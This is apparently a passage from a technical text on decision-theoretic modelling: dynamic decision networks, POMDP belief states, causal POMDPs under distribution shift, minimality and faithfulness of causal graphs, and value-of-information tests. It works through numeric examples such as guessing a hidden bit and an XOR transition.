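The difference is large even for the manager. If he makes ten weekly decisions and health still earns points in the week after the last decision, a single utility node would have 21 yes-or-no parents and more than two million entries in its table. Separate weekly rewards would need 42 entries in total. A diagram can omit the super value node if its utility nodes are understood to add up, as they are here.

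Russell and Norvig combine these elements in *Making Complex Decisions*, a chapter of their artificial intelligence textbook. They build a DDN by adding decision and utility nodes to a dynamic Bayesian network, which is a Bayesian network repeated over time. Their three-step lookahead example has reward nodes for the steps before the horizon and a utility node at the horizon that stands for all the rewards from then on. An agent can use this network to compare possible sequences of actions and observations, carry out the best first action, and repeat the process when the next observation arrives.

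Influence diagrams and POMDPs still had separate methods for finding optimal policies. *An integrated approach to solving influence diagrams and finite-horizon partially observable decision processes* (Hansen, 2021) combines a standard method for solving influence diagrams with one for solving POMDPs.

### What the causal assumptions exclude

Schulte and Poupart define a DDN over two consecutive slices, each containing state variables, an action, a reward and the agent's belief. Their definition includes three assumptions about the arrows:

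- No arrow runs from the next slice to the current one. Next week's illness can't cause this week's cough.
- A reward has no arrows to other nodes in its own slice. Points can't affect health or the visit in the week in which the manager receives them.
- An action has no arrows within its slice except to the reward. A visit to the doctor can therefore change the employee's health only from the following week.

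The assumption about rewards still allows an arrow from a reward to the next slice. This is useful because an agent that learns from experience may see its reward and change its next action in response. But *Agent Incentives* doesn't allow utility nodes to have children. To follow both definitions, a modeler can add a chance node that copies the reward and draw the arrow to the next action from the copy.

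The assumption that an action doesn't affect the current state fails if the time steps are too long. In one of Schulte and Poupart's examples, the state of a car includes its own brake light. If braking and the light coming on fall in the same time step, the action affects the current state. A program that learns to drive from such records could learn to brake in response to the light, even though the light is an effect of braking. Shorter time steps would put the light in the next slice. Schulte and Poupart use this assumption to simplify their proofs, but their main conclusions don't depend on it.

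Other definitions add nodes for further constraints. Verma and Srivastava give each action a variable that indicates whether the agent can carry it out in the current state. If it can't, the state stays the same. For a delivery robot, such a node would distinguish deciding to unload a crate from being able to unload it.

### Memory as arrows

In the basic network, the manager hears this week's cough but has forgotten last week's. Additional information links represent memory. An arrow Oₜ → Aₜ₊₁ means that the agent remembers the previous observation when it chooses Aₜ₊₁, and an arrow Aₜ → Aₜ₊₁ means that it remembers its previous action.

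An agent with full recall remembers every earlier observation and action, so its tenth action has ten observations and nine earlier actions as parents. If each is a yes-or-no variable, a policy for that action alone has to cover 2¹⁹ = 524,288 histories. Over ten steps, the network needs 100 information links, compared with 10 for an agent without memory.

Analysts can also draw only some of these links, and the result is a limited-memory influence diagram. It suits an agent with little storage, or a team whose members make successive decisions without telling each other everything they saw. Leaving out a memory link restricts the available policies, so it can lower the best attainable expected utility but never raise it. (Some memories turn out to be useless, and the graph can reveal many of them.)

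### Guessing a hidden bit

A small example shows how much an agent can gain from memory. A hidden bit starts as 0 or 1 with equal probability. It keeps its value from step 1 to step 2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise flips. At each step, the agent sees a sensor reading and guesses the bit's current value, earning 1 point for a correct guess. The sensor is right with probability 0.95 at step 1 and 0.80 at step 2. The graph has the same arrows in both slices, but the sensor's probability table changes.

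Without memory, the best policy is to guess whatever the sensor shows. The expected total is 0.95 + 0.80 = 1.75.

Adding the arrow O₁ → A₂ lets the agent remember the first reading. Suppose this reading is 1. The probability that the bit is 1 at step 1 is then 0.95, and before seeing another reading, the agent can predict the bit at step 2:

P(S₂ = 1 | O₁ = 1) = 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86

The old reading is therefore better evidence about the current bit than the new sensor is. If the new reading is 0, Bayes' theorem gives

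P(S₂ = 1 | O₁ = 1, O₂ = 0) = (0.86 × 0.2) / (0.86 × 0.2 + 0.14 × 0.8) = 0.172 / 0.284 ≈ 0.61

The agent should still guess 1 despite the contrary reading. If the new reading is also 1, the probability rises to about 0.96. In both cases, the best guess at step 2 repeats the first reading, which is correct with probability 0.86. The expected total is 0.95 + 0.86 = 1.81, so the memory adds 0.06 points.

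The second reading changes the agent's confidence but never its guess. It would change the guess only if the second sensor were right more than 86% of the time. An arrow A₁ → A₂ would also let the agent reach 1.81 points, because an agent that guesses whatever it sees at step 1 can recover the reading from its own guess.

Adding a third step shows why remembering one reading isn't always enough. Suppose the bit again persists with probability 0.9 and the third sensor is also right 80% of the time.

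| What the agent remembers | Correct at step 1 | Correct at step 2 | Correct at step 3 | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier readings | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 2.55 |
| The previous reading only | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 2.61 |
| All earlier readings | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.849 | 2.659 |

On its own, the reading from step 2 correctly predicts the bit at step 3 with probability 0.74, and the reading from step 1 does so with probability 0.788. Both are less accurate than the new sensor, so remembering only one of them would not improve the guess. But if the two earlier readings agree, they correctly predict the bit with probability about 0.87, and the agent should guess the value they share even if the third reading differs. If they disagree, it should follow the third reading.

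### Belief states

An agent doesn't have to store its whole history to make these choices. Ten readings of a hidden bit can form 1,024 different sequences, but the next guess depends only on how probable each value of the bit is now. This probability distribution over latent states is the agent's belief state, and for a single bit it reduces to one number.

After an agent with belief b takes action a and observes o, its new belief is

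b′(s′) = α P(o | s′) ∑ₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum predicts the next state from the old belief. The factor P(o | s′) then gives more weight to states that make the observation likely, and the constant α makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the example above, the prediction lowered the belief that the bit is 1 from 0.95 to 0.86, and the contrary reading lowered it further to about 0.61.

In the graph, a belief node Bₜ replaces the arrows from the distant past. It has arrows from the previous belief Bₜ₋₁, the previous action Aₜ₋₁ and the new observation Oₜ, and an arrow to the action Aₜ. The latent state has no arrow to the belief because it can influence the belief only through what the agent observes. In Schulte and Poupart's factored version, the agent chooses using its current observation and a belief about only the latent variables.

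As Russell and Norvig explain, the optimal action in a POMDP depends only on the current belief state. The agent can therefore treat its belief as the state of a new, fully observed MDP. This requires a correct model of the environment, because an agent that calculates beliefs from the wrong tables could discard useful information.

The new MDP has infinitely many states, because a probability can take any value between 0 and 1, but its value function is simple. Let b be the probability that the bit is 1. Guessing 1 has an expected reward of b and guessing 0 has an expected reward of 1 − b, so the value function is the larger of the two. Its graph is two straight lines that form a V, with the lowest point at b = 0.5, where the agent is least certain.

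The same reasoning applies to plans with several steps. A fixed plan specifies what to do after each possible observation. Its expected value is an average over the possible states, weighted by the belief, so plotting that value against the belief gives a straight line when there are two states and a flat surface when there are more. The value of the best plan at each belief is given by the highest line at that point, which makes it a piecewise linear and convex function of the belief. An algorithm can therefore represent this value for infinitely many beliefs by storing a finite list of lines.

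Russell and Norvig illustrate the method with a world that has two states, two actions and a sensor that is right 60% of the time. Of the eight different two-step plans, only four are best for some belief. Of the 2²⁵⁵ eight-step plans, all but 144 can be discarded. Even with this pruning, Russell and Norvig note that exact planning is often infeasible for problems with a few dozen states. Searching forward from the current belief takes less computation than comparing complete plans in advance, but the number of branches still grows exponentially. With two actions and two possible observations, a search ten steps ahead has 4¹⁰, or about a million, branches.

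### Causal POMDPs and changes in the environment

The belief update assumes that the agent knows the transition and sensor tables. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026), in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, consider what to do when those tables change. For example, a delivery robot that learned to drive in cities with mild weather may have to work where the ground is slippery and visibility is poor.

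They represent the environment as an unrolled causal influence diagram with a factored state. The transition model is a product with one factor for each state variable:

P(v′ | v, a) = ∏ᵢ Tᵢ(vᵢ′ | a, pa(vᵢ′))

Here pa(vᵢ′) stands for the values of the parents of Vᵢ′ among the state variables. Each parent is either in the previous slice or in the same slice, where it must come before Vᵢ′ in a fixed order. Observable variables count as state variables, so a sensor fault also changes one of the factors.

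A change in the environment is then a soft intervention on some of these factors. A slippery road changes how the robot moves, but not how its battery discharges if the graph has no arrow from the road to the battery. Ceriscioli and Mohan describe each change by a matrix that gives the probability of replacing each value xᵢ of a variable with each value xⱼ:

P(X = xⱼ | pa(X); σ) = ∑ᵢ pᵢⱼ P(X = xᵢ | pa(X))

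In this formula, σ is the intervention and pᵢⱼ is the probability of replacing xᵢ with xⱼ. They prove that an intervention of this kind can turn any conditional distribution into any other. But we can't always tell from the new frequencies which intervention took place. For example, a fair coin will land heads three times in four if something turns half the tails into heads, or if something turns all the tails into heads and half the original heads into tails.

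If the agent knows the intervention, it can put the new tables into the network and solve an ordinary POMDP. If it doesn't, it needs a belief about the domain as well, meaning which version of the environment it is in. The agent can't update its beliefs about the state and the domain separately, because each observation is evidence about both. Ceriscioli and Mohan therefore use a joint belief b(s, σ), with the update

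b′(s′, σ) = α P(o | s′) ∑ₛ P(s′ | s, a; σ) b(s, σ)

The hidden bit shows why this matters. Suppose that the agent considers two domains equally likely. In one, the bit persists with probability 0.9, as before. In the other, an intervention has replaced this tendency with a fresh toss of a fair coin at each step. After a reading of 1 from the 95% sensor and then 0 from the 80% sensor, the joint belief at step 2 is

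| | Bit is 1 | Bit is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Bit usually persists | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| New coin toss at each step | 0.13 | 0.51 |

The probability that the bit is 1 is now 0.35, so the agent should follow the contrary reading. The disagreement between the readings also raises the probability of the coin-toss domain from 0.50 to 0.64.

Ceriscioli and Mohan prove that the value function remains piecewise linear and convex in the joint belief for any finite number of steps, so algorithms that rely on this shape can still be used. They note that other kinds of uncertainty about the transition model can destroy this shape.

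If there are only finitely many possible domains, the theorem has a simple explanation. Adding the domain to the network as a latent variable that never changes, with arrows to the state variables it affects, gives an ordinary POMDP with a larger state. The theorem also covers infinite sets of domains, where the sum over domains becomes an integral. Planning still requires a lot of computation, however. With 20 states and 10 possible domains, the agent must track 200 combinations, which is already beyond the size at which Russell and Norvig warn that exact planning often fails.

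The agent also needs to start with a set of possible interventions, which act on variables already in its model. De los Riscos and Corbacho address a case in which a variable is missing from the model. Their simulated robot's usual route to a target is blocked by a fence that it can see through but not pass through. If the resulting loss of utility is surprising enough, the robot adds a hidden variable to its DDN and estimates the new probability tables, so that it can predict the effect of the fence and plan a detour.

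## When a network is minimal

A robot that meets an unexpected fence has too few variables in its network. A network can also contain more than it needs, such as an arrow that makes no difference, a node that affects nothing of interest, or a latent state that separates situations with identical consequences. Removing these makes the network easier to specify and solve. Arrows, nodes and states need separate tests, and reducing the number of one can increase the number of another, as when a network with fewer nodes needs more arrows.

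### What authors mean by "minimal"

Heckerman and Shachter define a minimal influence diagram by name. In their method, described earlier, the analyst chooses the parents Pa(xᵢ) of each chance variable xᵢ from the decisions D and the variables before it, so that

P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, D) = P(xᵢ | Pa(xᵢ))

This means that the decisions and the other earlier variables add no information about xᵢ once we know its parents. The diagram is minimal if the equation "would be violated if any arc [arrow] were removed".

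The definition of a DDN that de los Riscos and Corbacho give has no such requirement. But an unrolled DDN is an influence diagram, so the same test applies to it. The equation covers only arrows into chance nodes. (Removing the information links that an optimal policy can do without gives the minimal reduction, which comes later.)

*Probabilistic Similarity Networks* (2019) gives a related definition for knowledge maps, which are Bayesian networks of one person's beliefs. An arrow is superfluous if it can be removed without introducing an independence that contradicts what the person has asserted, and a minimal map has no superfluous arrows. Every arrow in a minimal map therefore indicates a dependence, while an arrow in an ordinary map indicates only a possible one.

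*Dynamic programming in influence diagrams with decision circuits* (2012) uses "minimal" in a different sense. There, an algorithm adds arrows to a diagram to make it easier to solve, and the result is minimal if the algorithm has added only the arrows it needs. Such a graph can contain many arrows that Heckerman and Shachter's test would delete.

### Testing an arrow

For Bayesian networks, the usual condition is causal minimality. *A General Framework on Conditions for Constraint-based Causal Learning* (2024) defines a distribution as causally minimal to a graph if it factorises along that graph but not along any graph made by deleting some of its arrows.

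A graph with 16 arrows has 65,535 such smaller graphs, but nobody has to check them all. *Shaking the causal tree* (2022) gives a test that takes one parent at a time. For every node Y and every parent X of Y, causal minimality requires that

X and Y are dependent, given all the other parents of Y

If X and Y are independent given Y's other parents, Y's factor in the product formula doesn't change with X, so the arrow from X to Y can be removed. Conversely, if the distribution fits a graph with fewer arrows, some node Y has lost a parent X in that graph, and Y's factor there doesn't involve X. Y is then independent of X given its other parents, so the test detects the unnecessary arrow. Therefore, 16 checks are enough for a graph with 16 arrows.

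In the manager's problem, a visit to the doctor helps an ill employee but makes no difference to a healthy one. A minimal network still needs the arrow from *visit* to *well next week*, because an arrow is needed if the child depends on the parent for at least one value of the child's other parents. *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the term local causal graph for the arrows that matter in a particular situation. The local causal graph for a healthy employee does not include the arrow from *visit* to *well next week*.

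### How a policy can hide an arrow

Unlike a Bayesian network, a decision network has a single distribution to test only after someone adds a policy. If the modeller then tests the arrows on that distribution, the result can depend on the agent's policy.

Suppose that the state S and the action A are bits, and that S is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The next state S′ is the XOR ("exclusive or") of S and A, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are equal. The table compares an agent that chooses its action by tossing a fair coin with an agent that copies the state.

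| State | Action | Next state | Probability if the agent tosses a coin | Probability if the agent copies the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

With the coin-tossing agent, someone who knows only the state or only the action would put the probability that the next state is 1 at 0.5, but someone who knows both can predict the next state with certainty. When the state is 0, changing the action from 0 to 1 changes the next state from 0 to 1, so the arrow from the action can't be removed. The arrow from the state can't be removed for the same reason.

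With the copying agent, the next state is always 0. A constant is independent of everything, so a graph with only the arrow S → A fits the data perfectly, without either arrow into the next state. But the action still affects the next state in this environment. If someone overrode the agent and chose action 1 in state 0, the next state would be 1. A planner using the smaller graph would wrongly conclude that the action has no effect.

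This behaviour can be optimal. If the agent earns a point whenever the next state is 0, its best policy is to copy the state. Successful control can thus hide the arrows that make it possible. Similarly, a good thermostat keeps a room at the same temperature in all weathers, so its records show no link between the temperature and the heating.

If the agent experiments occasionally, copying the state 99% of the time and doing the opposite otherwise, both arrows pass the test again. But the state and the action differ in only about ten of every 1,000 steps, so the evidence accumulates slowly.

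The modeller should therefore test the environment's own probability tables, or mechanisms. Heckerman and Shachter's equation does this because it holds for given decisions. Shachter and Ndilikilikesha (2013), in *Using Potential Influence Diagrams for Probabilistic Inference and Decision Making*, likewise write the distribution of an influence diagram as conditional on the decisions:

P(chance and utility nodes | decisions) = ∏ P(xᵢ | paᵢ), over all nodes except decisions

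No factor in this product belongs to the policy. An arrow from X into a chance or utility node Y is superfluous if changing X never changes the probabilities in Y's table, whatever the values of Y's other parents. Data can take the place of the table if every combination of state values occurs and the agent tries every action in each of them. (Graphs that also contain nodes for the mechanisms have their own form of minimality, which matters when someone tries to recover a diagram from behaviour.)

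The fair-coin bet from earlier is the XOR example with the state left out. Without a node for the coin, a minimal influence diagram can't have an arrow from the bet to the win, but Heckerman and Shachter's causal condition requires one. No diagram with only those two nodes is therefore both minimal and causal, but adding a node for the coin removes the conflict.

### Minimality and faithfulness

A distribution is faithful to a graph if it factorises along the graph and its only independences are those that d-separation finds. Faithfulness is stronger than causal minimality. A node and its parent are never d-separated, so if they are independent given the node's other parents, the distribution is not faithful. If a distribution is faithful to a graph, the graph therefore has no superfluous arrows. *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) notes that a distribution can satisfy causal minimality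 without being faithful.

The XOR example with the coin-tossing agent shows that a minimal graph can be unfaithful. Neither arrow into the next state can be removed, so the graph is minimal. But the next state is independent of the state and of the action, taken separately, even though each has an arrow into it. The doctor example in which treatment exactly offset visitors' poorer health was also minimal and unfaithful.

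The problem comes from the fair bits and persists when the transition is noisy. If the next state takes the wrong value 10% of the time at random, conditioning on either parent alone still leaves the probability at 0.5. If the state is instead 1 with probability 0.6 and there is no noise, the next state is 1 with probability 0.6 after action 0 and 0.4 after action 1, so the action's effect is visible without conditioning on the state.

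Methods that look for arrows by comparing two variables at a time will miss both arrows in the original example. De los Riscos and Corbacho discuss two measures of an action's effect that differ in this respect. Both use entropy, written H, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. The simpler measure is the reduction in uncertainty about an observation from knowing the action:

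H(S′) − H(S′ | A) = 1 − 1 = 0

The measure that their robot uses for changes over time also takes account of the variable's previous value. In the XOR example it becomes

[H(S′ | S) − H(S′ | S, A)] / H(S′ | S) = (1 − 0) / 1 = 1

which is its maximum. For the copying agent, however, the next state is never uncertain, so the ratio is 0/0. The robot's algorithm also adds further observation variables one at a time and stops when the gain is too small. If a variable were the XOR of two other observations, neither would help by itself and the algorithm could stop before finding either.

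Several conditions lie between causal minimality and faithfulness in strength, and authors don't agree on their names. *Faithful graphical representations of local independence* (2023) uses "minimal Markovness" as another name for causal minimality. *Conditions and Assumptions for Constraint-based Causal Structure Learning* (2021) uses the term for a stronger condition, under which two variables joined by an arrow must remain dependent whichever other variables are conditioned on.

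A causally minimal graph can still have more arrows than necessary if its variables are added in a bad order. Suppose we build the alarm network by adding alarm first, then burglary, then earthquake. Burglary needs an arrow from alarm, and earthquake needs arrows from both, because burglary and earthquake are dependent once the state of the alarm is known. None of these three arrows can be removed, so the graph is causally minimal, but the original graph has only two.

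| Condition | What it requires of a graph that fits the distribution | XOR graph, coin-tossing agent | Alarm graph with three arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal minimality | No arrow can go | Yes | Yes |
| Pearl's minimality | No other graph that fits shows all the same independences and more | Yes | No |
| Fewest arrows | No other graph that fits has fewer arrows | Yes | No |
| Minimal Markovness, in the stronger sense | Variables joined by an arrow stay dependent whatever else one knows | No | No |
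| Faithfulness | The graph shows every independence | No | No |

According to *On Learning Causal Structures from Non-Experimental Data without Any Faithfulness Assumption* (2018), Pearl's version of the argument for preferring a minimal graph can be a rule of method, which favours the theory that explains as many independences as possible. The argument then doesn't have to rest on a belief that nature is simple. The original alarm graph explains why burglaries and earthquakes are independent, whereas under the graph with three arrows their independence is a coincidence of the numbers. But such a rule can't guarantee that the preferred graph is the true one.

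### When the minimal graph is unique

The same distribution can have several minimal graphs. Illness → visit and visit → illness are both minimal for the doctor's records. In the XOR example with the coin-tossing agent, any one of the three bits is the XOR of the other two, so three graphs with two arrows each fit equally well. Only the one with both arrows pointing to the next state matches the order of events.

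The slices of a DDN are in time order, and the modeller can specify an order of the variables within each slice. If the order is fixed and the distribution is strictly positive (every combination of values has a probability above zero), there is only one minimal graph.

To see why, suppose two different sets of earlier variables are each sufficient to predict Y. Changing a variable that is missing from at least one of the sets then makes no difference to Y's probabilities. If every combination of values can occur, we can change all the variables outside the overlap, one at a time, without affecting those probabilities, so the overlap is sufficient on its own. Repeating the argument leaves a single smallest set of parents for each node.

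*Inferring dynamic genetic networks with low order independencies* (2007) applies similar reasoning to variables measured at successive times. It starts with an arrow from every variable at one time to every variable at the next. It then deletes each arrow whose two variables are independent given all the other variables at the earlier time. Under the paper's assumptions, one can make all these deletions at once. The remaining graph still fits the distribution, but removing any other arrow would break that fit.

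Two identical sensors break this rule. Suppose a heater reacts to thermometer X, and thermometer Z always shows the same reading as X. Once either reading is known, the other adds no information about the heater, so if the graph contains arrows from both thermometers to the heater, each arrow is superfluous according to the test. Deleting both would leave the heater unrelated to the temperature, so the modeller has to delete one and test the other again. Either choice gives a minimal graph. *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* describes the general case, in which an arrow from one variable can replace an arrow from another without changing any of the independences.

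The ambiguity arises because the thermometers never disagree. If they disagreed once in a thousand readings, the heater would follow X on those occasions and only the arrow from X would remain. But in a thousand readings, the modeller would have only about one useful case.

An intervention is more informative. Heckerman and Shachter define a set decision for a variable as a decision that can either fix the variable at any of its values or do nothing, and that directly affects nothing else. Someone who can set each thermometer's reading separately will soon discover which one controls the heater. Heckerman and Shachter prove that if a minimal causal influence diagram contains a set decision for every chance node among a variable's parents, those parents are the variable's causes.

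Heckerman and Shachter's coin bet has a similar symmetry. Winning and matching the coin always coincide, so they count each as a cause of the other with respect to the bet. If the person tossing the coin might cheat, the bettor can match the coin and still lose. Matching is then still a cause of winning but no longer an effect of it.

Strict positivity is sufficient but not necessary for the minimal graph to be unique. In the XOR example, half the combinations of values have probability zero, yet there is only one minimal graph when the variables are ordered state, action, next state.

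### Removing barren nodes

Some nodes can go along with all their arrows. Suppose someone wants to know how probable an alarm is and has no information about whether the security company called. Summing over the possible calls c gives

∑꜀ P(b) P(e) P(a | b, e) P(c | a) = P(b) P(e) P(a | b, e)

because the probabilities of a call and no call add up to 1. The call node therefore disappears.

Shachter (2013), in *Intelligent Probabilistic Inference*, gives the general rule that a node is barren if neither it nor any of its descendants is asked about or has a known value. Removing a barren node leaves the answer unchanged. Whether a node is barren depends on the question. If somebody reports that the company called, the call becomes evidence about the alarm and has to stay.

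Removing a barren node can also make other nodes barren. For a question about burglary alone, the modeller can remove the call, then the alarm, then the earthquake. *Pruning Bayesian Networks for Efficient Computation* (2013) points out that a barren node need not be d-separated from the variable of interest. Burglaries and calls are dependent, but an unobserved call doesn't change the probability of a burglary. A method that removed only independent variables would keep the alarm and the call. Removing barren nodes is still a standard first step in simplifying a network, according to *Structural Dimension Reduction in Bayesian Networks* (2026).

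Shachter and Ndilikilikesha explain that one can remove any node from an influence diagram if it is unobserved, has no children and isn't a utility node. This includes decision nodes, because if a decision affects nothing, every choice is equally good.

If the agent that guesses a hidden bit at two successive steps can earn a point only for the first guess, the second guess has no children and can be removed. The second sensor reading informed only that guess, so it can be removed next, followed by the bit's second value, which leaves only the first slice. If the second guess could also earn a point, its reward node would keep the entire second slice in the network.

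These removals depend only on the graph, and special probabilities may make other nodes irrelevant too.

A node with children can also be removed, but this can add arrows to the graph. Shachter's method first reverses the arrow to each child, and each reversal gives the two nodes each other's parents. For example, ten steps of the hidden bit and its sensor, without the guesses and rewards, form a graph with 20 nodes and 19 arrows. Removing the latent states leaves 10 nodes, but each reading then depends on all the earlier ones, so the graph needs 45 arrows.

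### Merging latent states

A latent state may be necessary but have more possible values than the problem requires. Suppose the manager's model distinguishes colds from flu. The points are the same as before, and the same for both illnesses. The other numbers are as follows.

| Health this week | Chance of a cough | Well, cold or flu next week, after a visit | Well, cold or flu next week, without a visit |
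|---|---|---|---|
| Well | 0.1 | 0.90, 0.07, 0.03 | 0.90, 0.07, 0.03 |
| Cold | 0.8 | 0.60, 0.40, 0 | 0.30, 0.70, 0 |
| Flu | 0.8 | 0.60, 0.10, 0.30 | 0.30, 0.20, 0.50 |

Colds and flu lead to different illnesses the following week, but the chance of being well is the same after either. Merging them into a single state, "ill", gives exactly the two-state model from earlier sections. The manager's belief can now be a single number instead of two.

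Bisimulation makes this reasoning precise. It allows states s₁ and s₂ to merge if, for every action a, they have the same expected reward and the same probabilities of each observation, and if

∑ₛ′∈C P(s′ | s₁, a) = ∑ₛ′∈C P(s′ | s₂, a)

for every group C of merged states. The condition refers to the groups that the modeller is trying to find, so one starts with large groups and splits them. First, put states together if their rewards and observations match. Then split any group whose members have different chances of reaching some group, and repeat until nothing changes. Here the first step gives {well} and {cold, flu}, and no split follows. If flu patients recovered with probability 0.5 after a visit, the algorithm would separate the two illnesses, because "ill" would no longer have a fixed recovery rate.

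*Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) states a similar requirement for models that learn a latent state from observations. Simplifying the current state and then predicting the next one should give the same result as letting the real environment change and then simplifying its new state.

Another approach starts from the agent's history. A predictive state describes a situation by the probabilities of future observations under each possible course of action, so two histories that give the same predictions count as the same state. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) uses a closely related idea, the causal state, which together with the current action contains at least as much information about the next observation as any other summary of the history. If a hidden bit were set by a new coin toss at each step, past sensor readings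 would not help predict future ones, so a single causal state would be enough, even though the bit has two values.

The predictions must cover every action. According to *How to Throw Away Information in Causal DAGs*, a simplified variable f(X) keeps all the information in X about Y if

P(Y | f(X)) = P(Y | X)

In the XOR example with the coin-tossing agent, replacing the state with a constant satisfies this condition when Y is the next state, because each next state has probability 0.5 given the current state alone. But the agent could then no longer control the next state. Conditioning on the action as well as the state shows that a constant can't replace the state.

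A state can also be too small because it leaves out part of the history. *A Graphical Approach to State Variable Selection in Off-policy Learning* (2025) concerns learning from the records of another policy. In one of its examples, each action depends directly on the previous action, so a state with only the current measurements violates the Markov property. A graph with one node for each whole state can hide this violation, particularly when states, actions and rewards share variables. The paper therefore recommends against such graphs.

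How much information a latent state should retain depends on its purpose. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* requires it to retain all the information that the observations provide about the environment's state, so that the same model can serve many tasks. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that an agent that only has to maximise its reward may not need to predict observations accurately. Its latent state is action-sufficient if the agent can do as well with it as with the full history.

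Suppose the manager can see whether the employee is ill and also has a thermometer that shows a fever for flu but not for a cold. A model must distinguish the two illnesses to predict the thermometer reading, but if it only has to decide about visits, it can still merge them because both respond equally well to treatment. If a new drug worked only against flu, the merged model could not represent when to use it.

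## Which observations a single decision can ignore

The tests so far concern arrows into chance and utility nodes. Information links need a different test. A link is unnecessary if the agent could choose equally well without the information it provides.

### The value of an observation

An agent earns 1 point for calling a fair coin correctly. The diagram's arrows are coin → call, coin → points and call → points. If the agent sees the coin before calling, it can always earn the point. Without the coin → call arrow, every policy is right half the time, so the best expected utility is 0.5. The coin's value of information is therefore 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. This example comes from *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024).

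In general, for a variable X and a decision D,

value of information of X = V\*(with X → D) − V\*(without X → D)

where V\* is the value of an optimal policy. An observation is material in a model if this difference is greater than zero. For the manager who can find out whether an employee is ill before deciding on a visit, the difference is 83.2 − 80 = 3.2 points.

Decisions have no probability tables, so adding or removing an information link changes only which policies are available. This makes it straightforward to compare the model with and without the link. The value of information can't be negative, since an agent can always ignore what it sees. The values with and without the link can also be converted to dollars, but their difference then only approximates the value of the information (Shachter, 2013, *Efficient Value of Information Computation*).

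The definition also covers variables that the agent can't currently see. For the program that recommends calories from a step count, we can find the value of observing physical activity by adding a link from activity to the recommendation and comparing the best values achievable with and without it. This works only for variables that aren't descendants of the decision.

Knowing which observations are immaterial makes it easier to find an optimal policy. A deterministic policy picks one option for each combination of observed values. If the decision and the observations are all yes-or-no variables, there are 4 such policies with one observation, 65,536 with four, and more than four billion with five.

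### The requisite test

Calculating the value of information requires a full model, but a test based on d-separation can rule out some observations from the graph alone. Let U_D be the set of utility nodes that descend from the decision D. An observation X is nonrequisite if

X is d-separated from U_D, given D and all the other observations

Otherwise, X is requisite. The test includes only utility nodes that descend from the decision, because the agent's choice doesn't affect the others. It conditions on D to block the path X → D → U, which shows only that the agent could react to X, not that reacting would be worthwhile.

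Everitt and colleagues apply the test to a university that uses a program to predict applicants' grades. The program sees each applicant's high school and gender, and its utility is the accuracy of its prediction. The graph has these arrows:

- race → high school → education → grade → accuracy
- high school → predicted grade → accuracy
- gender → predicted grade

The example assumes that gender has no effect on education or grades. The program doesn't see race or education, and the table shows what happens if one adds a link from either to the prediction.

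| Variable | Path to accuracy that avoids the prediction | Does another observation block it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school | Through education and grade | No | Requisite |
| Gender | None | – | Nonrequisite |
| Race, if added | Through high school, education and grade | Yes, high school | Nonrequisite |
| Education, if added | Through grade | No | Requisite |

The minimal reduction of a graph with one decision is what remains after deleting the information links from all nonrequisite observations. Here, only the link from gender to the prediction goes. (With several decisions, one may have to repeat the test after each removal.)

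The result for one variable depends on what else the agent observes. If the program can't see the high school, nothing blocks the path from race to accuracy, so a link from race would be requisite. If the program can see the quality of the applicant's education, the high school becomes nonrequisite. (A program can also react to race indirectly, through the high school, which raises a separate question about fairness.)

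The calorie program shows the difference between a new source of evidence and a processed version of an old one. Everitt and colleagues point out that if the program also receives an estimate of walking distance based only on the step count, the estimate is nonrequisite. It can't add any information about physical activity beyond what the step count provides. But dirty gym clothes would be requisite, because they are a separate effect of activity.

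One of Shachter's diagrams has three decisions in a row, and the agent knows five variables when it makes the last one. Only one of the five is requisite for that decision, so if all five are yes-or-no variables, the policy needs a table with 2 rows instead of 32.

### Tracing the paths by hand

A variable can be useful even if it is independent of everything that affects the utility. Suppose that the manager hears the employee cough, and that both smoking and illness can cause a cough. The relevant path is

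smoking → cough ← illness → well next week → points

Assume that smoking is independent of illness and affects nothing but the cough. Smoking alone is then no evidence about whether the employee will be well next week. But the cough is a collider, and because the manager knows about it, the path between smoking and illness is open. An employee who coughs is less likely to be ill if he smokes, so smoking is requisite if the manager can observe it.

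Everitt and colleagues describe a way to find such paths by hand. One first marks the decision and the other observations, then starts at a utility node that descends from the decision and moves against the arrows without passing through marked nodes. At any unmarked node, one can turn around and follow the arrows forward. On reaching a marked node while moving forward, one can turn back against the arrows. Every variable reached this way, apart from the decision and its descendants, passes the test.

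In the example, the search goes back from points to illness, forward to the cough, which is marked, and back to smoking. If nobody had heard the cough, the search would stop there.

### Why nonrequisite links can go

The proof that nonrequisite observations are worthless uses the theorem that d-separated variables are independent. Let o be the values of all observations except X. If X is nonrequisite, then for every option d and any two possible values x and x′,

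E[∑ U_D | d, o, x] = E[∑ U_D | d, o, x′]

Conditioning on d gives the same result here as setting the decision to d, because the formula holds all the decision's parents fixed. The equation therefore means that learning X doesn't change the expected utility of any option.

An option that is best when X = x is also best when X = x′, so the agent can pick one best option for each o and use it whatever the value of X. No policy that uses X can do better in any situation. Since the decision has no effect on the remaining utility nodes, removing the link from X leaves the best expected utility unchanged.

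This proves that at least one optimal policy ignores X, but other optimal policies may still use it. For instance, if two predictions for an applicant are equally good, the program could use gender to choose between them without losing accuracy.

Removing several links at once requires another step, because two observations might each be useless only while the other is available. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for correctly guessing a hidden bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A sensor that is right 80% of the time sends its reading to two displays. The agent guesses correctly with probability 0.8 whether it sees one display or both. Each display is therefore immaterial, but removing both lowers the probability to 0.5.

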